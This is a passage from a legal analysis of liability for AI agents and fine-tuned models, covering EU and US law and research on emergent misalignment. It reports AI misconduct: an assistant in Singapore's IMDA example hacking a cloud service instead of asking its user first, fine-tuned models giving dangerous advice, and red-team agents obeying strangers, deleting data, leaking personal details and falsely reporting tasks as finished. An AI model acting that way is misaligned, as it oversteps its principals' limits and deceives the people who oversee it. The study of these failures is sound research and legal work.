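Under older product liability law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defense but denies it for defects that arise within the manufacturer's control from causes such as software or updates, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification. This exception can also cover defects that arise as a system learns.

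A manufacturer has control if it makes a change, such as adding a component or modifying the product, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else making one. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting the component.

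The ability to supply updates counts as control even if the manufacturer never uses it. Control tests can give a company an incentive to supervise its product less, and this rule removes some of that incentive. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can hardly claim that it can no longer update the agent, but a company that publishes a model and cannot update other people's copies has a better argument.

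Under the directive, control determines how long a manufacturer remains liable for its product, whereas in *Akamai* it made one party's acts count as another's. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer directed anyone, though the manufacturer's consent can matter when a third party changed the product.

### Which losses the directive covers

Only human beings can be injured persons under the directive. They can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health. They can also recover for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work, and for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property they use only for work.

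The rules treat property and data differently. If a defective agent makes a freelance photographer's laptop overheat and fail, she can claim for the laptop even if she uses it for both work and family. But she cannot claim for a picture the agent deletes if she uses it for both. If she can restore the picture from a backup for free, there may also be no financial loss to compensate. In Austria, the new rules will remove a €500 deductible for property damage, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

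The directive does not cover financial losses unless they result from a covered type of damage. Someone injured by a defective product can recover lost wages, but someone whose AI agent makes a bad purchase cannot recover the price. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, and the directive would not change that. The directive also excludes claims based only on a privacy breach or discrimination, although other laws may cover them. It therefore leaves out much of the harm that office and shopping agents are likely to cause, including the sellers' $400,000.

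When the directive applies, a manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, because the test is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. A notice that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" would therefore not be a complete defense.

### National laws and the missing directive on fault

The directive covers only products launched after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected it in May 2026. Products launched earlier stay under the old rules, but a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

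A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late with theirs. In September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, and twelve countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed France, Ireland, Austria and four others as still at an early stage. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. Germany's new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

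In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person usually can't sue a private company under the directive itself. The courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for its delay. The outcome could then depend on whether the old law covers software. Differences between countries should shrink once they have all written the directive into national law, because it lets them set stricter or looser rules only where it provides for this. Jones Day still expects that countries could interpret it differently.

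Deployers mostly remain subject to national rules on fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

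Without it, a person harmed by a deployer's carelessness has fewer legal rules to help prove their case than someone suing a manufacturer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for new rules with Jahangir (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided on the question, as are the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

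### United States: a barred defense, a bill and a ruling on products

The United States has no federal equivalent of either EU law. California's AB 316 is much narrower, since it only bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy for the harm. The word "modified" extends the rule to the contractor from the refund case, whom a law that mentions only developers and deployers could easily miss.

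Under AB 316, a defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. If the sellers sued in California, none of the companies could blame the agent, but the system provider could still blame the contractor's fine-tuning, and the contractor could blame the payment connection. The law doesn't help much to assign responsibility when several companies changed the same agent.

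It may also be difficult to separate the barred argument from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument would rarely excuse a company that let an agent make payments and then faced a claim over wrong ones, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally using it contrary to its intended purpose.

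Like Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, the bill would give a deployer a new legal role when it changes the system. The marketplace's order to fine-tune the model would therefore matter under the bill, while a deployer that carelessly used an unmodified agent would mostly answer under other law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

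For now, American courts have to decide whether existing product liability law applies to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to verify users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations.

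The EU directive makes a similar distinction between software and information. The distinction probably makes agents that act easier to cover than chatbots that only talk, since deleting a file or sending a payment does more than convey an idea. But an agent's action often follows from text its model wrote, so a defendant could still dispute whether a defect is in the software or the information.

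*Garcia* is weak authority for a general rule. The judge ruled before trial, assuming the allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it. *Garcia* would also do little to help the sellers, because American product liability law generally does not compensate purely financial losses.

### A deployer held to its chatbot's words

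*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a claim against a deployer can require little technical evidence. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page on the airline's website that explained this policy.

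A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented the policy and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal reasoned that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

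The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline offered the chatbot to customers and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal did not need to know who had built it, whether anyone had changed it since its launch, or why it gave the wrong answer.

The case would help a customer if the marketplace's agent had promised them a refund. It would help the sellers less, because they did not rely on anything the agent told them. It does not settle whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from a supplier if the supplier's update had caused the error.

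### Singapore's table of control

IMDA's discussion paper lists what each main actor typically controls, and what reasonable care might then require of it, in the case of Alice, who had told her AI assistant to ask before any high-impact action. At midnight, when booking for a popular class opened, the cloud service that held her details was down for maintenance. The assistant wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have asked her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. It hacked the service, which prolonged the outage and exposed other customers' documents.

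| Party | What it controls | Measures the group considered |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, guardrails, stated limits on use | Train the model to follow instructions, build guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, and disclose remaining weaknesses |
| Tool provider | How the tool works and who can use it | The browser tool worked properly, so the question is whether it should also have blocked dangerous actions, for example by blacklisting known harmful sites |
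| System provider | The agent's design, added instructions, choice of tools, approval features | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids illegal acts, provide means of oversight, and disclose remaining risks |
| User | The goal, the limits, monitoring and approvals | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive steps, and monitor it as far as one can expect of a non-technical person |
| Cloud company | Very little of the agent | Take standard security measures, and perhaps guard against agents specifically |

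Alice's case has no deployer, but the paper's annex covers that role. Deployers control an agent's permissions, its human oversight procedures and the context it works in. They could be at fault for using an agent for the wrong task or for failing to test and monitor it periodically. In the refund case, the relevant facts would include the marketplace's decision to let the agent pay without approval and what staff checked between June and August.

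The table uses control to determine how much care each party owed in its own work, whereas the *Akamai* test attributes one party's acts to another. This approach suits negligence law and avoids the need to find a single party that controlled the whole agent. But a claimant would still have to prove that the party owed a duty. The group doubted whether the system provider's relationship with the cloud company was close enough for that, since the same reasoning might create a duty to everyone in the world.

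It was also unclear how much more Alice should have done. She had already given the agent a sensible instruction, and constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The system provider had disclaimed responsibility for unexpected actions, and the group feared that if every company could do this, users would bear the risk. Singapore law limits some disclaimers, but Singapore has no general product liability regime for AI like the one in the EU directive, so more depends on negligence and contract law.

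The group also recognized that the hack could have happened even if every party in the table had taken reasonable care. In that case, a table of reasonable measures cannot determine who should pay, but a strict liability rule can if it covers that type of loss and the claimant can show a defect.

### Choosing between roles and control

Companies can predict their liability more easily when it depends on their role than when it depends on control. A system provider that sells an agent under its own name in the EU can expect to be treated as its manufacturer and can insure itself accordingly. The outcome of a control test is much harder to predict because it may depend on how a jury interprets instructions and technical support. But the advantage of roles shrinks when someone changes the agent, because whether a change is a "substantial modification" can be as hard to predict as whether one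 company controlled another.

A role-based rule also makes it easier to establish whom to sue. A trademark on a product or a chatbot on a company's website may be enough, whereas the *Akamai* litigation took nine years to reach its final rule on direction or control. But identifying the manufacturer does not prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, so an injured person may still need logs and replays. The directive's presumptions do more than its role definitions to make defect and causation easier to prove.

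Companies with several roles cause few problems for either approach. A marketplace that builds and brands its own agent has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Parties without a role are harder to deal with. The contractor that fine-tuned the refund model may fall entirely outside the high-risk rules, and the directive does not cover the sellers' loss. A control test can cover the contractor because it depends on who chose the training chats, whether or not the law gives that company a role.

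Companies can also evade responsibility under each approach. Under a control test, a company can supervise less or give up its right to intervene. Under a role-based rule, it can prohibit high-risk uses in its terms while knowing that customers ignore the prohibition, or split one large change into several small ones in the hope that none is substantial. The EU directive makes evasion harder because it uses roles to identify the defendant and keeps that defendant responsible while it can still supply updates. A manufacturer can escape this continuing responsibility only by actually giving up the ability to supply updates, which most companies that sell access to a hosted agent could not do without abandoning their business model.

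## Responsibility when fine-tuning changes the model

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model in ways that the people who chose them didn't intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, the model misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

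### How far a narrow training set can reach

The measured rate of misbehavior depends on how the questions are chosen. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is the better estimate, and it would still be alarming in a product with thousands of users.

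Betley's team also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control misbehaved broadly, so the broad misbehavior seemed to come from training on insecure code given to users who had not asked for it.

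The secure-code control is more useful for assigning responsibility because it separates the decision to fine-tune from the choice of examples, and different companies may have made those decisions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses, by 6.5% in one class of models, so they count only the difference between a model tuned on insecure code and the same model tuned on secure code. An investigator who compared the tuned model only with the original would wrongly attribute the effect of fine-tuning itself to the examples.

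The educational control has held up less well. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misbehavior on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests and presented them as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of advice made the model broadly misaligned, as bad code can. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which a human reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

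Training on the insecure code doesn't seem to cause emergent misalignment in most models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. But a model's resistance to one dataset is weak evidence that it will resist another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

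### Causes, detection and repair

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. They named it the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the ones who would give such answers.

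In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

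If this explanation is right, the developer's training taught the model how villains behave, and the modifier's examples led it to behave like one. The fine-tuning still created the behavior, because the released model would not have acted this way. The developer also contributed, but it is hard to call that contribution careless, since any model trained on ordinary web text will learn about villains.

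The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test questions still showed no misbehavior. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a developer has for its own models and anyone has for an open-weight model. A customer who can only send requests to a hosted model lacks that access, so the developer should be expected to take this precaution.

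Misalignment caused by fine-tuning looked easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

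Some of these repairs only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with this formatting was still 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good conversations *after* the insecure code worked better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same formatting request.

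Other results are also less secure than they looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples. But the good and bad answers differed in length, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that early stopping removed the misbehavior in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed it in another.

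### What a company could have foreseen

Researchers had shown before 2025 that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A company that tuned a model in 2024 could therefore foresee that the model might help with a dangerous request. It had much less reason to expect that training on examples of bad code would lead the model to volunteer dangerous medical advice. After the 2025 papers, a company that sells or performs fine-tuning can hardly call this kind of harm unforeseeable. This is especially true of OpenAI, whose own researchers extended the finding. A court would probably expect a specialist contractor to know this work, but it would probably be more lenient with a small business.

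A company that considers an effect too unlikely to worry about because it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models should weigh that probability against the effort of checking. Asking each of the 48 fixed questions once takes little effort, and if GPT-4o gave bad answers an average of 6% of the time across those questions, doing so would have revealed at least one bad answer about 95% of the time. Since the 2026 work on hidden triggers, a careful tester should also ask questions that resemble the training data.

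The research is weaker evidence about the refund case because the contractor's chats all followed the refund policy, which makes them more like the secure code than the insecure code. However, even without a theory of personas, people could foresee that a model trained on the chats customers liked best might become too generous with refunds. That risk was closely related to the training data and existed before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment.

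Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, rather than what the company knew, and it covers the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. A developer that releases a model in 2027 and can still update it in 2029 therefore can't rely only on what people knew in 2027. Member states can remove this defense for some products.

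The defense also depends on whether someone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone had predicted it. If fine-tuning has a side effect that no researcher has described, but a few dozen ordinary test questions would reveal it, the defense should fail. A manufacturer could reply that nobody had a reason to ask those questions, but that sounds more like an argument about negligence.

### A developer's hosted fine-tuning service

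In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples and the developer changes the weights. In the process described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer writes at least ten example conversations in a required file format, uploads them, and names a base model. OpenAI runs the training and returns the name of a new model, which the customer uses through OpenAI's servers.

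Under the adapted test, a company is responsible for someone else's act if it made a benefit depend on the act and set how or when the other party performed it. Read literally, the test covers the upload, because customers can't get a tuned model without uploading a file and OpenAI prescribes the file's format. But the upload itself harmed nobody; the choice of answers in the file shaped the model. The formatting rule doesn't affect whether the code in an answer is secure, so that choice remains the customer's act alone.

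Screening involves the developer more directly in what the training data contains. Microsoft checks training data in its hosted service and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then evaluates the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. Customers still choose their data within these limits, so screening doesn't make their choice Microsoft's act. But the screening itself is Microsoft's act, and a court could ask whether Microsoft did it carefully. The failure message in Microsoft's documentation lists hate, self-harm and violence, and insecure code contains none of these. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect data that looks innocent may get past such safeguards.

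A developer can also take precautions during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends that companies hosting fine-tuning mix selected safety examples into the customer's data, which adds little overhead. A developer that skipped this step would need to explain why, though the later work on hidden triggers makes it less certain that the step would have prevented the harm.

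The customer ordered the training run, so the run counts as the customer's act as well as the developer's. Responsibility for the settings may need to be assigned separately. In OpenAI's example, the request names only a model and a file, and the returned record shows ten passes over the data. If a model behaves well after two passes and badly after ten, the number of passes contributed to the harm. The developer is responsible for the default number of passes, and the customer is responsible for any change it made to that number. OpenAI saves only the last three checkpoints, so an investigator might have to repeat the training to find out how the model behaved after fewer passes.

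Suppose a developer gave a discount to customers who fine-tuned its model on a set of answers the developer had written, and those answers caused the harm. Adding the answers would count as the developer's act, because the developer made the discount depend on adding them and decided what they contained. It would not count as the developer's act if the customers had chosen the examples themselves.

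This arrangement is becoming less common, at least at OpenAI. According to its retirement schedule, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4o is January 14, 2027. After that date, anyone who wants to replay a tuned GPT-4o as evidence would have to try to arrange continued access.

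### An open-weight model that a stranger alters

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a company it has never heard of downloads them, trains the model on insecure code and sells the result as a coding assistant. The company chose the training examples and ran the training on its own machines. The developer offered the company no incentive to do this and didn't decide how or when it was done, so none of the company's actions count as the developer's.

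Publishing a guide to fine-tuning wouldn't make the developer responsible for the harm, because the modifier is free to ignore the guide. The developer would be responsible if it gave free computing time, or a place in its online store, only to those who trained on a dataset it named, and that dataset caused the harm. It would then have directed the training that caused the harm, even if it never learned who had taken up the offer.

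The developer still answers for publishing the weights. It can foresee that strangers will fine-tune them, some of them badly, and it can't recall the copies. Schreiber and Goldstein's results would give a claimant a more specific argument against developers of very large models, since only those models showed the effect consistently. But the claimant would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Withholding the weights would have prevented the harm, but it would also have prevented every useful modification, and courts may be reluctant to call ordinary publication negligent. Providing a warning about known side effects, with a set of test questions to run after tuning, would demand much less of the developer.

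### A contractor that follows a deployer's specification

In the refund case, the marketplace ordered the fine-tuning and the contractor carried it out. The more detailed the order was, the more of the contractor's work counts as the marketplace's. If the order was "make the agent friendlier", the marketplace is responsible for ordering a friendlier model, and the contractor alone is responsible for training on highly rated chats. If the order was "train on every chat with five stars, three passes", the marketplace is also responsible for the selection of chats and the number of passes.

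The contractor remains responsible for what it did, but following instructions affects whether it was careless. It has a good defense against a negligence claim if it warned the marketplace about selecting chats by rating and was told to go ahead, but a poor one if it noticed the problem and said nothing.

If the marketplace had asked for a random sample and the contractor had used only five-star chats because they were easier to extract, the choice would have been the contractor's alone, and responsibility would shift to the contractor. An investigator therefore needs both the order and the training file. The investigator may also have to retrain the model as the order required, because a departure from the order matters only if the agent would otherwise have refused the late refunds.

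A specification can also omit the training choice that caused the problem. Most orders describe the desired result but not the learning rate or when to stop training, which Schreiber and Goldstein found can determine whether a model misbehaves. The contractor is responsible for those choices unless the deployer made them, since they are the kind of technical detail a deployer hires a specialist to handle.

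### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

The Product Liability Directive can give a different answer because it assigns liability by role. It doesn't cover the sellers' financial loss, so the photo storage example is more useful here. Suppose a firm other than the assistant's maker fine-tuned the assistant and sold the new version, which deletes family pictures that the original would have left alone.

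Having sold the new version, the firm counts as a manufacturer if its change was a *substantial modification* outside the original manufacturer's control. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they set no threshold, the change has to meet both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
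- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Deleting pictures without being asked is a new hazard and a change in performance that the original maker presumably didn't foresee. The firm would then be liable without proof of carelessness, and a new ten-year limit on claims would begin when it supplied the modified assistant. The size of the training set and the cost of the training don't matter.

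Under the condition about foresight, a developer that studied the literature and listed emergent misalignment among the risks of fine-tuning might have foreseen the change. The modification might then not be substantial, and the firm might not become a manufacturer. A court could avoid this odd result by requiring the developer to have foreseen the specific change in performance in its assessment, not just the general possibility that fine-tuning can go wrong.

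Under the directive, a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model and may leave no part untouched. The closest equivalent is to replay the incident with the original model and show that it also deletes the pictures. Because the directive refers to parts, a court would have to accept that a behavior can count as one.

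For a hosted service, assigning responsibility by role gives almost the opposite result from the control test. A developer that runs the training makes the change itself, or at least consents to it, so the change stays within its control. The customer therefore probably doesn't become a manufacturer just by tuning the model, and the developer can't argue in its defense that the defect arose after release. The customer can still be liable as the manufacturer of an agent that it builds with the tuned model and sells under its own name. An injured person could then sue both the developer and the customer, even if the customer chose every training example.

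Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models because their licenses typically allow anyone to modify them. If that permission counts as consent, every stranger's fine-tuning is within the developer's control, and a developer that published the weights commercially could be liable for all of it. The recitals limit what counts as consent, but only for added components, and expressly permitting modification goes further than staying silent about it. Courts will probably look for consent to something more specific than modification in general, because otherwise hardly anyone who altered an open-weight model could count as its manufacturer.

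The contractor may have a defense that isn't part of the control test. The maker of a defective component isn't liable if the defect is attributable to instructions from the manufacturer of the whole product. If the company that built the photo assistant ordered training on a particular dataset and the dataset caused the deletions, the contractor might avoid all liability under the directive. The wording doesn't cover instructions from a deployer that isn't also the manufacturer, so a contractor should find out whether its client is the manufacturer.

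### The one-third compute threshold

The AI Act has a separate rule for deciding when a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't define the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

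For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning uses far less. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or piece of a word. One of the original experiments trained a model with 32 billion parameters for a single pass over 6,000 examples of insecure code, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists it. If each example had 500 tokens, the training took

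$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (6{,}000 \times 500) \approx 6 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. To reach 10²⁵ with a model of that size, a modifier would need about 100 billion such examples. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, but even the lowest one is far out of reach.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the fine-tuning run |
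|---|---|---|
| The original training took 3×10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | 17 million |
| Original figure unknown, model classed as a systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | 5.8 million |
| Original figure unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3×10²² | 58,000 |

The threshold applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. In a hosted service, it may be unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, which again points toward the developer.

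The Commission chose to measure compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A relative threshold avoids penalizing those who modify small models. A modification above the threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the duties on copyright and on summarizing training content. It may also create systemic risks that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as deliberate because most companies that fine-tune a model should not take on a provider's obligations.

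These reasons are for deciding who must write documentation, and even a modifier above the threshold must document only its own changes. If the original model is classed as a systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not binding and, in the Commission's words, are "not applicable to other Union laws, including on liability." A firm whose fine-tuned assistant deletes family pictures may therefore have made a substantial modification under the directive, and may have been negligent, even if it stayed 17 million times below the threshold.

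Compute would be a poor measure of harm. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers on a wide range of subjects, and about 120 good examples largely reversed the change. The amount of training did matter in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, where the largest model was still aligned after 8 steps but misaligned by step 40. But both points are so far below the compute threshold that it can't distinguish them.

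One response to the Commission's consultation, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, favors evaluating capabilities directly but accepts that a compute threshold could provide legal certainty in the near term. Evaluating capabilities directly would help classify models but would help little in assigning liability, because a model can become dangerous without becoming more capable. Comparing a model's behavior before and after fine-tuning would suit that purpose better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes a benchmark for this comparison that covers eight kinds of misbehavior and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless control.

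## Responsibility when tools or other agents are connected

A company can turn a harmless model into a harmful agent in an afternoon by connecting it to a tool, and this change leaves no training data for anyone to inspect later.

### What the agent can reach

IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. If the model had only been able to suggest commands, the same output would have deleted nothing unless a person ran it.

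Several parties can give an agent too much access. Suppose the refund agent only needs to read the order database. The tool provider might offer a connection that can also change orders, the system provider might accept it without restricting it, and the marketplace might approve the result. IMDA's annex lists overly broad access as a possible error by tool providers and by whoever supplies or runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates an agent's steps and picks the tool or model for each one. An investigator should find out which party knew what the agent would use the connection for, because that party could most easily have restricted it.

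An agent with the right permissions can still cause harm if a tool returns misleading data. Suppose the order database takes its delivery dates from a courier, and the courier starts reporting each parcel's latest scan instead, including scans at its returns desk. The agent would treat a jacket delivered in March as delivered in May and refund it, correctly applying the policy to the wrong date. The courier may not know that any agent reads its data, and IMDA counts the context in which people use a tool as outside the tool provider's control. It would be hard to call the courier careless unless it had promised to announce such changes. The system provider knew that payments depended on the date and could have added a check.

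An error in one company's program can also affect another company's program, and this happened before AI agents existed. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials and its software lost access to outside market prices. A trading firm's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court held the trades binding. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer knew when writing the program, and the programmer had not known of the mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have believed those prices were genuine.

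The majority's question suits a program that follows fixed rules but works badly for an AI agent, which can make choices its programmer never considered. As IMDA notes, a company could use this unpredictability to disclaim responsibility. The dissenting judge's question avoids this problem but makes it harder for companies to know which deals courts will uphold.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

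In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people outside a company can talk to agents that have real tools. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and almost unrestricted use of their own virtual machines, and they could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

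The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed strangers, ran destructive commands, used up computing resources and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Some attacks failed, and one agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

In one of the failures, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could run commands, so it proposed resetting its entire email setup and did so once she approved. The agent lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A tool for deleting one message would probably have prevented this, so restricting an agent's tools doesn't always make it safer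 if it keeps a powerful general-purpose one.

Another agent refused to give an outsider a social security number contained in an email. When the outsider asked it to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for the privacy harm lies with the person who requested the email or the party that built the agent without safeguards. Under the adapted test, each is responsible for its own act, since neither directed the other. An outsider's deliberate wrong can sometimes relieve a careless party of liability, but usually not when that party neglected a precaution meant to prevent that wrong.

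The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often they happen in ordinary use. It would still help a claimant show that a company connecting an agent to a mailbox in late 2026 could have foreseen a leak.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to decide how the main federal anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The defendant was Perplexity, an AI company that makes a web browser called Comet. The browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A purchase on Amazon works like this:

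1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyze the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser follows the instructions, exchanging data with Amazon from the user's computer and through the user's account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows criminal penalties and civil claims, and under a similar California law.

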